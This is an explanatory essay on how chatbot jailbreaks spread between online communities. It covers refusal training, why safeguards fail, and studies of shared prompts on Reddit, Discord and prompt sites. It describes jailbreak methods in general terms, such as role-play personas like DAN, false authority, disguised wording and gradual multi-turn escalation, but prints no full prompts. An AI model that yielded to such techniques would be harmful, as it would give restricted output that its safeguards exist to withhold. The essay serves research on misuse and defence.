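# How jailbreak techniques spread through online communities

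## What a jailbreak is and where people share them

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. The word comes from early iPhone owners, who "jailbroke" their phones to install software that Apple did not allow. People jailbreak chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with ordinary language. They get answers to requests the chatbot would normally refuse by setting them inside a story or a false claim. Since late 2022 people have posted jailbreaks on Reddit and Twitter (now X), shared them in Discord chat rooms, collected them on websites and built paid products on them.

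The safeguards include every measure against misuse: training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts.

### How a chatbot learns to refuse

The large language models behind these chatbots first learn to continue text from an enormous body of writing, and at that stage they do not consistently refuse any kind of request. They learn to refuse in later training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. The company writes a policy for each sensitive subject, and a model answers sample requests that include the policy. Another model discards the unsafe answers. The chatbot then trains on the remaining answers with the policy text removed from the requests, so that it learns to apply the rules without seeing them. Next, it answers more requests, a grading model scores each answer,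 and training makes the chatbot more likely to respond in ways that score highly.

Up to and including o3, OpenAI graded its models on whether they had rightly complied or rightly refused, which depended on what the user appeared to want. Yuan and colleagues show how easily this goes wrong: o3 fully answered one wording of a technical question but refused another that asked for the same facts and sounded more sinister. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the grade to a product, r = h × s, where h scores the answer's helpfulness and s its safety, each from 0 to 1. An answer with s = 0 earns nothing however helpful it is, while a safe partial answer still earns something. In a controlled comparison, the new method made a model safer on requests with both innocent and harmful uses, and left it about as safe as before on openly malicious ones. The model's behaviour now depends less on the user's apparent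 intent, which jailbreakers can easily fake.

Filters run outside the model. Anthropic runs automated classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models. It describes the biology classifiers as smaller AI systems that look for restricted requests and harmful outputs. When one detects either, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with less ability in biology. The trade site IT Brief New Zealand reports that Fable 5 can also block harmless prompts when the classifiers cannot clearly identify them as safe. A company can also monitor a customer's requests over days or weeks, notice a pattern that no single message reveals, and suspend the account.

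### Why a refusal gives way

*Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) gives the standard explanation of why jailbreaks work, which identifies two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to follow instructions and to be safe, and these aims can conflict when a harmful question is embedded in instructions that are harmless in themselves. The second is mismatched generalization. A model learns language from far more text than it learns refusal from, so it can understand a request in an unusual form that its safety training didn't cover. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) supports this with combined attacks, in which techniques that a model resists individually succeed when used together.

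Another, more basic weakness is that models receive the developer's instructions and the user's message as one stream of text. In work that the programmer Simon Willison summarised in 2026, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models cannot reliably tell privileged text, such as the developer's instructions, from the rest.

Most jailbreaks work in one of a few ways, and many combine several:

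- In role-play, the user asks the model to answer as a character whom the rules do not bind.
- With false authority, the user claims a status or permission that would justify an exception.
- Disguised wording puts the request in another form, such as a translation exercise, so that training and filters fail to recognise it.
- In a gradual conversation, the user starts with innocent questions and builds on the model's own replies until it gives an answer it would have refused at the start.

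Writing for a Taiwanese IT community, chichi0513 (2026) recounts in *Day 9｜Jailbreak* that Microsoft publicised a version of the gradual method in April 2024 and found that it usually took fewer than ten exchanges. Each message can look harmless by itself, so a filter that reads one message at a time will tend to miss the attack. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites evidence that appeals to emotion, authority and logic make jailbreaks substantially more successful, and that stronger models can be more susceptible to them than weaker ones.

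### Measuring whether a jailbreak works

Researchers usually measure how well a jailbreak works by its attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests that a model answers when someone uses that jailbreak. The rate depends heavily on what counts as an answer. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early large study of jailbreaks posted online, counted a reply as a success only if it gave what the question asked for, not just a general description of the topic.

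Researchers tested six models on 390 questions from 13 forbidden areas. GPT-3.5 answered 41% without a jailbreak, 68.5% on average with one, and 99.8% with the most effective one. The average jailbreak therefore added about 27 percentage points, much less than the headline rate suggests. The 41% starting rate was high largely because the questions covered legal opinions and political lobbying as well as malware and physical harm.

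A success rate also doesn't measure how dangerous the answers are. Anthropic points out that some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehaviour while others unlock a wide range of harmful output, and that AI developers and governments have no agreed way to describe this difference. The company has proposed a scale for cybersecurity, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, that takes into account how much capability a jailbreak adds and how broadly. A jailbreak that works for many different forbidden requests is called universal.

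### What is not a jailbreak

Prompt injection is the attack most closely related to jailbreaking. Someone plants instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page, a PDF or an email, and the model follows them instead of the user's. The user is usually the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is trying to get past the model's limits. As chichi0513 observes, prompt injection changes which instructions the model follows, jailbreaking escapes its safety limits, and a single attack can do both.

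An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, so its maker cannot monitor its use or withdraw it. Some of these models refuse so little that users don't need a jailbreak. Dolly, a 2023 model from the company Databricks, answered 85.7% of Shen and colleagues' forbidden questions without one. Criminal sellers advertise uncensored models as a way to avoid jailbreaking mainstream ones. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports on one such subscription service.

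A stolen account gives its buyer someone else's paid access. This hides the buyer's identity and saves the fee, but the model still refuses whatever it would refuse the rightful owner, so a buyer who wants forbidden answers still has to jailbreak it.

### The places where people share them

| Venue | Who can read it | Who moderates it |
|---|---|---|
| Public social media (Reddit, X, TikTok) | Anyone | The platform's staff, plus volunteers on Reddit |
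| Chat servers (Discord, Slack) | Anyone with an invitation | The server's owners, with the platform behind them |
| Prompt-sharing sites (FlowGPT, AIPRM) | Anyone | The site's operators |
| Code repositories (GitHub) | Anyone, if the owner makes them public | The repository's owner, with the platform behind them |
| Underground forums, where people discuss and trade cybercrime methods, tools and stolen goods | Members, sometimes only vetted ones | The forum's administrators |

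Invitation-only groups range from Discord servers that admit almost anyone who asks to a Slack group that admits only professional testers of AI systems. On some Discord servers, Shen and colleagues saw members ask one another not to post prompts on public sites, where AI companies might notice them.

*PromptTrend* (2025) tracked jailbreaks across several platforms and first observed 42.9% of them on Discord, which it attributes to fast conversation and light moderation. That share depends on which servers and sites the researchers watched. The project also found that very few of the attacks worked on the models it tested: 2.8% for those from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub.

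Prompt-sharing sites are more for finding prompts than discussing them. Users upload prompts under tags such as "jailbreak", and others search for them. JailbreakChat, an early site that stopped updating after May 2023, let visitors vote on how well each prompt worked.

### Who takes part, and why

Many ordinary users have tried something like it. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly in mid-2024. A little over a quarter had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give, or about two thirds of those who had ever met a refusal. Entertainment, curiosity about the limits and wanting a particular piece of information were about equally common reasons. The survey counted any attempt to get past a refusal, however simple, so it is weak evidence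 of how many people copy jailbreaks from a forum. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would often be a better name for these attempts.

Some people jailbreak models to write fiction. Filters handle this motive badly because a novelist and a person with worse plans may ask for the same scene. One respondent in the British survey mentioned a gory passage in a book they were writing with AI help. Sexual fiction also appears in the prompts themselves, and one prompt from FlowGPT was evidently written for that purpose alone. When Shen and colleagues tested it with a request for campaign emails, GPT-3.5 refused because its "sole purpose" was "satisfying men's desires".

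A smaller group of people invent and publish jailbreaks. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023. Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, and many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested these systems in the open. Status was another motive, and one interviewee had written a post about ChatGPT that about 100,000 people saw. Others tested models for a living or hoped to, and one said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." The market for this work has since become more formal. Anthropic now invites security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

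None of the 28 admitted to wanting to do harm. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to confess a crime to a researcher, and they studied only those who shared their work openly. Evidence of criminal use comes from security firms and the trade press. For instance, *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking hacker who built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. Such cases show that some people have criminal motives, but not how common those motives are.

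Technical training matters less than one might expect in any of these groups. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people of varied backgrounds to write jailbreaks and found that they often succeeded whatever their expertise in language models. Inie and colleagues note, however, that participants who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking highly tended to do better. If so, the knowledge that helps is something people can pick up from other jailbreakers.

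### From DAN to late 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and screenshots of jailbreaks soon appeared on Twitter and Reddit. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees described the early scene as "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter".

The best-known early jailbreak, DAN (short for "do anything now"), dates from that winter. Users told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN who had no rules to follow. The earliest copy that Shen and colleagues collected was posted on January 8, 2023, on a subreddit for sharing prompts, and variants reached other subreddits and Discord about a month later. The text may be somewhat older, since their data from the main ChatGPT subreddit starts in February.

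A prompt family is a group of jailbreak prompts so similar in wording that they probably descend from a common text. DAN was the first large one. Shen and colleagues call such a group a "community", so their figure of 131 jailbreak communities, which later papers repeat, counts prompt families, not groups of people. The original DAN family stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching against it.

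Some online communities formed specifically to share jailbreak prompts. The subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members in Shen and colleagues' 2023 data and more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb (2025). Many of those members presumably only read the posts. At about the same time as the ban, X changed its terms to forbid jailbreaking from January 2026, and displaced Reddit users began joining Discord servers.

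The Discord community BASI was already well established. Pliny the Liberator, a jailbreaker known for breaking each leading model in turn, founded it in May 2023, according to VentureBeat. Notes to a later Latent Space podcast interview with Pliny and a collaborator, John V, reposted as *Jailbreaking AGI*, list 40,000 members for what seems to be the same server. The number appears to come from the organisers. Even so, BASI appears to be the largest jailbreak community still running, at less than a fifth the size of the banned subreddit. A forum on Lemmy, free software for running Reddit-like sites, has the same name as the subreddit, but urlert, a service that checks websites for risk, rates its traffic as low.

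## How jailbreaks move between communities

Knowing who belongs to a community is not enough to work out where its jailbreaks came from or where they went next. Researchers have studied this using a 1960s theory of how new practices spread and counts of publicly posted prompts. The theory is well developed, but the counts are much more limited, and the most detailed ones cover 2023.

### Diffusion and its stages

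The sociologist Everett Rogers set out the theory in his book *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He defined diffusion as the process in which members of a social group communicate something new to one another through particular channels over time. If a hundred people start doing the same thing independently, the practice hasn't diffused under this definition, because no one communicated it to them.

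Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, applied Rogers's theory to cybercrime forums. They describe five stages in a person's decision about an innovation, which for a jailbreak would run roughly like this:

1. Knowledge: the person learns that the jailbreak exists and how it works.
2. Persuasion: they form an opinion of it, often from other people's comments.
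3. Decision: they try it, and take it up or reject it.
4. Implementation: they put it to regular use.
5. Confirmation: they keep it, adapt it, or drop it if it disappoints them.

Adoption means regular use, so it starts only when people begin using a jailbreak. Many public posts come from people who are still asking whether a prompt works, so posts are an unreliable measure of use.

Rogers also listed features that make people adopt something faster: a clear advantage, a good fit with their needs and values, simplicity, a chance to try it first, and results that others can see. A copied prompt does well on most of these. Trying it takes a minute, and a screenshot shows others the result. The advantage may not last, though, because the AI company can remove it overnight by changing the model.

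Rogers divided adopters into five groups by when they adopt. The first 2.5% are innovators, who like new things and tolerate uncertainty. The next 13.5% are early adopters, whose opinions other people respect. The early majority (34%) follow them, then a more sceptical late majority (34%), and finally the laggards (16%). Dupont and colleagues treat the percentages as indicative only. The groups are also hard to use while something is still spreading, because researchers can't say who was early until they know how many people eventually adopted it.

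Dupont and colleagues judged that criminal use of AI was at an "experimental curiosity stage" in the first half of 2025, with a small core of innovators and no critical mass. Their judgement covers all criminal uses of AI, not just jailbreaking, and the models have improved a great deal since.

### The text, the family and the idea

People often change an innovation as they adopt it, which Rogers called re-invention. Jailbreakers do this constantly, so it matters whether a researcher is following a text copied word for word, a prompt family that includes edited versions, or an idea, such as having the chatbot play a character without rules. One person can explain an idea to another without sharing a prompt.

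Suppose two strangers independently think of the role-play trick. One posts a prompt on Reddit on Monday, and the other posts one on Discord on Thursday. Nothing has diffused by Rogers's definition, but a researcher who sorts prompts by the trick they use will record a jailbreak that spread from Reddit to Discord in three days. Comparing the prompts' wording avoids this error, because the average jailbreak in 2023 was 555 tokens long (several hundred words), and two strangers are very unlikely to write half of that the same way.

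If a Discord user reads a jailbreak on Reddit and writes a new version in Portuguese, the technique has spread, but a researcher who compares wording will miss it. Counts based on wording therefore tend to understate how far jailbreaks spread, while counts based on ideas tend to overstate it. To settle a particular case, a researcher would want further evidence, such as a link, a credit to the original author, or an odd mistake that appears in both versions.

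Matching by meaning can also confuse jailbreaks with harmless prompts. When Shen and colleagues mapped their 2023 prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks were close to innocent prompts for role-playing games.

*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how much grouping texts by wording misses. It studied Tensor Trust, an online game in which each player writes instructions for a language model that guards a virtual bank account, and tries to talk other players' models into granting access. The attacks are prompt injections, not jailbreaks, but players can copy and edit them in the same way. The study grouped the texts into families by their overlapping five-character sequences, with a cut-off of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A research assistant who didn't know the study's purpose then read 30 pairs that this rule had separated but a cut-off of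 0.5 would have joined. In all 30 pairs, the texts read as edited copies of each other, so the rule was separating related texts near the cut-off. The two texts used the same technique in 73% of the pairs.

Even complete records can leave it unclear whether someone invented a jailbreak independently. The game logged every attack, so Chen and colleagues could check whether a player had received a text before first using it. But some players used a text that others had used earlier, with no record of having received it or anything like it, and Chen and colleagues had to put them in a separate category. These players might have thought of the text alone or picked it up in a conversation outside the game.

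### A simple model of the spread

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, turned the theory into an equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). He tested it on eleven kinds of household goods and found that it predicted the peak in sales, and the timing of the peak, well. In numbers of people, the equation is:

dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

For a jailbreak, the symbols would mean the following:

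- N is the number of people who have adopted it so far.
- M is the number who will ever adopt it.
- t is time, here in days, so dN/dt is the number of new adopters per day.
- p is the daily chance that a person who hasn't yet adopted it will do so without any influence from those who have.
- q is the strength of imitation. It adds qN/M to that daily chance, so imitation matters more as more people adopt.

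The last bracket, M − N, is the number of people who have yet to adopt the jailbreak. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, call p the innovation parameter and q the imitation parameter. People who read about a jailbreak in the news and people who invent it themselves would both count towards p, so the model allows for independent invention but can't separate it from publicity.

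In an invented case with M = 10,000, p = 0.01 and q = 0.2, once 2,000 people have adopted the jailbreak, everyone else has a daily chance of 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.05 of adopting it. With 8,000 people left, that gives 400 new users a day. If q were half as large, the chance would be 0.03 and there would be 240 new users a day. The number falls by less than half because p is unchanged and accounts for 80 new users a day in both cases.

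These values make for a very fast spread. For ordinary products, typical values are around 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q per year, not per day. Starting from nobody, the equation gives these totals:

| Day | Users if q = 0.2 | Users if q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,400 | 950 |
| 14 | 4,600 | 2,500 |
| 28 | 9,400 | 6,500 |

The number of new users per day peaks around day 14 with the higher q and around day 21 with the lower one. In both cases nearly all of the 10,000 have adopted the jailbreak after two months, because the model assumes that everyone in M eventually will. Weaker imitation only delays adoption, but the delay could matter a lot because jailbreaks usually work for a limited time. If the AI company fixed the weakness on day 14, halving q would keep the total to 2,500 instead of 4,600. If the fix took two months, halving q would make almost no difference.

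Nobody appears to have fitted the Bass model to jailbreaks, though researchers have applied it to related subjects. *Strong Regularities in Growth and Decline of Popularity of Social Media Services* (2014) includes it among models of how interest in social media services rises and falls. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) notes that researchers have also used it to study AI patents, but that few quantitative models exist even for the spread of AI itself.

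Fitting the model requires N, the running count of users, which no outsider knows because the public record contains only a running count of posts. M is just as uncertain, since it might mean a few hundred criminals or most of a large subreddit.

Another obstacle is that people stop using jailbreaks. Langrené and colleagues describe an extension that subtracts a term μN for adopters who give up, where μ is the share who do so per day. In the invented case, if 5% of users gave up each day, the total would level off at about 7,700 instead of approaching 10,000. A steady 5% suits a product that people gradually tire of, but it fits jailbreaks less well because a change to the language model can make one useless to everyone at once.

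Even a good fit wouldn't prove that people had copied one another. Chen and colleagues point to shared exposure as the classic alternative to influence. Connected people may act alike because the same thing reached all of them. For example, the release of a new chatbot could set off a burst of similar jailbreaks in several communities that had no contact with each other.

### Following 1,405 prompts through 2023

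The study by Shen and colleagues, which covers December 2022 to December 2023, is still the closest thing to a record of jailbreaks moving between communities. It is now best read as history, because most of the prompts were written for GPT-3.5 and OpenAI blocked most of those that the researchers retested before the end of 2023.

Researchers collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources: three subreddits, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. Of these, 1,405 (9.3%) were jailbreaks. The websites supplied 509, Discord 469, Reddit 425 and the datasets 2.

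Shen and colleagues identified jailbreaks mainly by the tags users had put on their own posts, such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass". Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly. This shows that people can recognise a jailbreak when they read one, but not that users had tagged the prompts correctly. When Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) later reused the data in *JailbreaksOverTime*, they called the labels inaccurate and first relabelled the prompts by hand.

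The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, and 632 of those (79%) shared only one. Shen and colleagues conclude that amateurs did most of the sharing. But 28 accounts (3.5%) stayed active for more than 100 days and shared nine jailbreaks each on average, about 18% of all the prompts. The busiest account posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly adapted its prompts from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Accounts like this may have spread many of the jailbreaks between communities, though an account isn't necessarily a person, and someone with different names on Reddit and Discord would probably count twice.

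To find families of prompts, the researchers first measured the edit distance between every pair, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. ("Prompt" and "prompts" are one edit apart.) They converted this distance into a similarity score and linked two prompts if the score was above 0.5. This produced about 4,500 of the 986,000 possible links, or 0.457%.

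They then ran the Louvain algorithm, which finds clusters in a network. It starts with every prompt in its own group and moves prompts into neighbouring groups wherever this raises a score called modularity. This score is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share expected if the links were random. When no move raises the score, the algorithm treats each group as a single point and starts again. Shen and colleagues tried four algorithms and chose Louvain because it reached the highest modularity.

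The result was 131 families. That number depends on the cut-off, which the researchers chose after looking at how the similarity scores were distributed, so it shouldn't be read as the number of jailbreak ideas in circulation. One idea can span several families, as DAN did. Of the eleven largest families, four have "dan" among their ten most distinctive words and a fifth has "betterdan". People evidently reused the character in prompts worded quite differently from the original.

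About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families appeared in two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The large ones reached seven sources and 24 accounts and lasted 208 days, ranging from 68 to 280. The large families probably did last longer, but the way the researchers measured duration exaggerates the difference. They counted from a family's first prompt to its last, and a family with forty prompts has many more chances than a family with three to include a very early or very late one.

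Jailbreaks generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord. They tended to reach websites last, on average 23 days after the first sighting on either platform. This lag is consistent with people copying prompts from conversations into prompt libraries.

One family, which the researchers named "Anarchy", moved much more slowly, taking 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The delay looks deliberate, given the requests on Discord to keep prompts off public sites. It's a single case, but it shows that a fairly open group can sometimes hold a text back for months, even though this one eventually got out.

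According to Shen and colleagues, the places where people share jailbreaks shifted late in 2023. Until August, Reddit and Discord accounted for at least 62% of new jailbreaks every month. From September, more than 75% came from websites, and two of the large jailbreak families appeared only on FlowGPT, where users had begun to offer prompts and models together as a kind of service.

The shift may be narrower than it sounds. Two of the three websites had no prompts in the data after June, so the website share from September on comes entirely from FlowGPT. Three of the six Discord servers also had none after September. The figures show only that FlowGPT grew while several other sources in the sample stopped adding prompts. People who left those servers could have moved to FlowGPT or to Discord servers outside the sample.

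### Do jailbreaks spread because they work?

Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on and adapt prompts that work, while other prompts soon disappear. The comments under the posts fit this account, since commenters often discuss whether the prompt works.

The test results only weakly support the idea that more effective prompts spread further. On GPT-3.5, prompts from the eleven large families had an average success rate of 68.5%, and a sample of 129 prompts from the other families averaged 64.4%. That gap of four percentage points is very small compared with the difference in how widely the prompts spread. The gap is wider in the share of tested prompts that succeeded more than 80% of the time, which was 67% for the large families and 39% for the rest. Still, 16 of the 129 less popular prompts worked more than 95% of the time, and half of those came from Discord.

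Spreading could also make a family more effective, because a popular prompt attracts more people who edit it, and they are more likely to repost the versions that work. The tests can't separate the two explanations, because the researchers averaged results from five prompts in each large family, including the earliest and the latest. Comparing only the earliest prompt of each family would be a fairer test of whether initial success predicts later spread.

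A jailbreak's popularity can also make it more popular. JailbreakChat listed its prompts by votes, highest first, so visitors would naturally have tried the top ones first and then voted on them. Piet and colleagues use the votes as a signal of how successful a jailbreak was over time. This is reasonable up to a point, but some of the votes probably reflect a prompt's high position on the page.

Much better evidence comes from Tensor Trust, because the game recorded both what each player saw and what they did next. Chen and colleagues analysed 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. Players could read the full text of any attack on their account and see whether it had worked. For each attack a player received, the researchers picked up to five others that were circulating among similar players at the time but never reached that player. They then checked which of these texts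 the player used against someone else within a week.

Players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them and 0.72% of the attacks that had failed, and used only 0.03% of the texts they had never received. They copied successful attacks quickly, with 81% of the reuse over two weeks coming on the first day.

Chen and colleagues compared the same text across players it had beaten and players it hadn't, to check whether successful texts were reused more only because they were better written or came from more impressive opponents. After adjusting for the defence in place and the attacker's identity, they found that the reuse rate was 7.3 percentage points higher among players the text had beaten.

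They also looked at near-misses, where the model's reply began with "access granted" but continued with other text, so the game scored it as a failure. Most of these looked like successes to the research assistant. Players reused only 1.0% of them, hardly more than for plain failures, so they were copying attacks that worked in the game and not just ones that looked impressive.

This is good evidence that success leads people to copy an attack, at least when they can see it succeed. Someone on a forum usually sees only a stranger's claim that a prompt works, perhaps with a screenshot, and has to test it. The game also openly rewarded attacks, and most of the copying came from players who were already attacking others. Even in the game, players left 90% of the attacks that had beaten them unused for the following week.

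Together, the two studies suggest that how well a jailbreak works matters most once someone has come across it, and that other factors determine who does. A prompt that works 95% of the time may not spread if it is posted on a quiet Discord server, while a mediocre one at the top of a popular page gets tried thousands of times. Rogers made a similar point about products. In an example that Langrené and colleagues retell, hardly anyone adopted the Dvorak keyboard, though Rogers considered it much better than the standard layout.

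### Measurements since 2023

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to monitor Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X and security forums for new jailbreaks and related attacks. Automated agents checked each platform every hour, filtered posts by keyword, and used a language model to check the rest for relevance. From January to May 2025 this produced 352 candidates. The software could read 312 of them, and 198 remained after the researchers removed those too similar in meaning to another. Discord supplied 85, Reddit 62, GitHub 36 and the forums 15, while the final breakdown does not include X.

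Those numbers show where the system found jailbreaks, not how they moved. The design allows for tracking over time, with repeat tests after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, but the published results are a single snapshot. The paper's diagram of a jailbreak passing from forums to GitHub, then to Discord and X, and finally to Reddit is a hypothetical example. Gasmi and colleagues write that the system can distinguish independent discoveries from reposts, but they don't test this. The most useful evidence on spread may well have been among the 114 prompts removed as near-duplicates, since a jailbreak copied to a second platform would show up as a near-duplicate.

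The study's conclusion that jailbreaks develop on Discord before moving to slower platforms goes further than its data support. Discord had the most prompts and the highest success rate, but neither fact shows that the prompts on Reddit or GitHub came from there.

The study's low success rates, about 2% overall, are useful for comparing platforms but probably understate the success a person would have by copying an original prompt. The researchers ran each prompt in 71 altered forms, including translations and codes, and averaged across all of them. Many of those alterations could easily have stopped a prompt from working even if it worked as posted.

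The 2026 studies add detail but don't fill the gap. The October 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues tracks copying more closely than any earlier work, but its data come from a game and end in February 2024. Dupont and colleagues studied criminal forums from January to July 2025. They queried a security company's archive about how people were discussing AI and its malicious uses. The search returned 12,707 threads, of which they kept 163, with 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums.

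Dupont and colleagues selected threads about AI and crime, and 12.8% of the themes they coded in them concerned getting around the safeguards of mainstream chatbots. Because of that selection, the figure doesn't measure how common jailbreaking is among criminals, and data from a single seven-month period can't show whether it was growing. The researchers also left out discussions of AI pornography, a known motive for jailbreaking.

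The study does show some of the channels. Forum members posted complete prompts for others to copy, explained general principles, and compared how easily different models could be jailbroken. They also shared academic papers. In July 2025, one member linked to a paper, released the month before, on a new jailbreak method. So techniques reach these forums from published research as well as from other jailbreakers, and an account that covers only Reddit, Discord and prompt websites misses the research route. In March 2025, members of one of the more exclusive forums asked for a section on AI, and the administrators created it.

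### What public posts leave out

All of the forum studies count people who post, and posters are a small minority of members. In Shen and colleagues' data, the 225 jailbreaks from r/ChatGPTJailbreak came from 183 accounts, a little over 1% of its members at the time. The other members may have used the prompts every day or never, so nobody can place them in Rogers's stages. A community could go quiet because its members had lost interest, or because they already had a working prompt and no reason to discuss it.

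The order of posts is also a weak guide to where a jailbreak began, because researchers can record only the first copy in the places they monitor. If someone wrote a prompt in a private chat in March, and it reached a monitored subreddit in April and a monitored Discord server in May, the data would show it starting on Reddit. Monitoring more places would reduce the problem, but the people most concerned with secrecy are the least likely to post where researchers can see them.

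Evidence from criminal forums has its own problems. Dupont and colleagues warn that members may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves and share mostly common knowledge, which hides their real expertise. Security analysts also join these forums under false identities and have to contribute regularly to stay credible. An unknown number of the messages may come from them, which makes the discussion look busier than it is.

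Some jailbreaks are easier to count than others. Shen and colleagues extracted prompts that followed each community's standard layouts, such as a table with the prompt in one cell. This works for a jailbreak written as a single block of text, but much less well for one that develops gradually over a conversation, which people may share as advice about how to begin and when to push. If jailbreakers have moved towards gradual methods, counts of posted prompts will miss more of their activity than before.

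Records of real conversations with chatbots would avoid many of these problems, because they show people using jailbreaks and not just talking about them. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) drew on several of the few public collections and found that jailbreaks from specialised communities were mostly no more complex, or only slightly more complex, than conversations on general platforms. That would make them easy to share. But some of the collections have no dates, and in others the conversations are clustered in short periods, so they can't be used to follow a jailbreak over time.

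Piet and colleagues also lacked dated records, so they built a substitute from archived 2023 copies of JailbreakChat. They sampled jailbreaks for each day in proportion to their votes. Together with relabelled prompts from Shen and colleagues, this gave them 3,900 dated jailbreaks from February to December. The dates are partly simulated, since they use a prompt's votes on a given day as a proxy for how many people were using it. Chatbot companies have the real figures in their logs, but Piet and colleagues explain that privacy restrictions keep researchers from testing on that traffic directly.

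## How people learn to jailbreak from one another

Thousands of people can use a shared jailbreak prompt without learning to write one. Someone who copies a working prompt from Reddit can get forbidden answers until the AI company changes the model and the prompt fails. Then they have to look for another. A user who understands why the prompt worked can instead read the refusal, guess which part has stopped working and rewrite it.

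Skill transfer means that one person learns from another how to do something, rather than only receiving the finished product. A user who can repair a jailbreak prompt, and not just paste it, has a skill but may have worked it out alone.

How much a fix achieves depends partly on the balance between these two kinds of user. If nearly everyone relies on copied text, a fix stops nearly everyone until somebody posts a replacement, but it may delay people who can write their own jailbreaks by only a few hours. In the winter of 2022–23, most of the hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, though the models of that time were much easier targets.

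### Having a prompt and knowing why it works

Several stages lie between pasting a prompt and understanding it. Yu and colleagues changed or removed parts of the most effective prompt in their collection to see which ones mattered. Renaming the model's character made little difference, but removing either of two other elements cut the success rate by almost half. Someone who had only the text couldn't tell which parts mattered.

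Yu and colleagues also point out that many variants of DAN differ only in the character's name. The name hardly matters, so a large number of variants is poor evidence that the people who made them had much skill.

Some knowledge about jailbreaking is easy to write down but not very useful. For example, longer prompts tend to work better, but Yu and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.2 between a prompt's length and its success rate. Length therefore accounts for only about 4% of the variation, so knowing this rule isn't enough for a beginner to write a good prompt.

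The more useful knowledge is often tacit, meaning people can apply it but struggle to put it into words. Inie and colleagues asked their interviewees to share their screens and talk through an attack as they carried it out, because this can bring out things people wouldn't think to mention. One interviewee described making "snap judgments about what techniques will work". Another compared the techniques to a "pile of powders and potions" rather than a toolbox, because people normally know what a tool does.

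Inie and colleagues sorted what interviewees told them into 35 specific techniques and 12 broader strategies. Techniques often went out of date sooner than strategies, so someone who has learned a strategy should need less help after a fix than someone who has memorised a few techniques. But even experienced jailbreakers may be wrong about why something works. Most interviewees kept no orderly record of their prompts or results, so they had little to check their intuition against.

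### What social learning theory predicts

Criminologists have long argued that people learn to commit crimes from other people. The American sociologist Edwin Sutherland gave this idea its full form in 1947 and called it differential association. He argued that people learn the techniques of a crime, and the motives and excuses for it, mainly from those they are close to. They become more likely to offend when the views they hear in favour of breaking the law outweigh the views against.

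Ronald Akers later developed this into social learning theory, which has four parts:

- Differential association is the balance of a person's contacts. For jailbreaking, it would include how much time they spend with people who do it and with people who disapprove.
- Definitions are the person's own views about whether the act is acceptable. A new jailbreaker might learn to think of refusals as censorship, for instance.
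- Differential reinforcement is the balance of rewards and punishments, such as admiring replies on one side and a suspended account on the other.
- Imitation is copying what others do, which matters most when someone is starting out.

Jailbreaking often isn't a crime, but the way of learning that the theory describes should still apply. The theory predicts that people who become active in a jailbreaking community will jailbreak more than they did before, and will pick up the group's reasons for jailbreaking along with its methods.

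It also predicts that people will learn more in some places than in others. Sutherland thought films and newspapers played only a small part in teaching crime compared with personal contact. A prompt-sharing site is like a newspaper, while a Discord server where members answer each other's questions is more like a group of friends. If Sutherland was right, people should learn more on the Discord server, even if they can find just as many prompts on the site.

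The main rival explanation is that people teach themselves. A chatbot responds within seconds, so a jailbreaker can quickly test one idea after another alone. Getting a forbidden answer is also rewarding in itself. If most learning happens this way, communities may matter mainly as places to show off the results.

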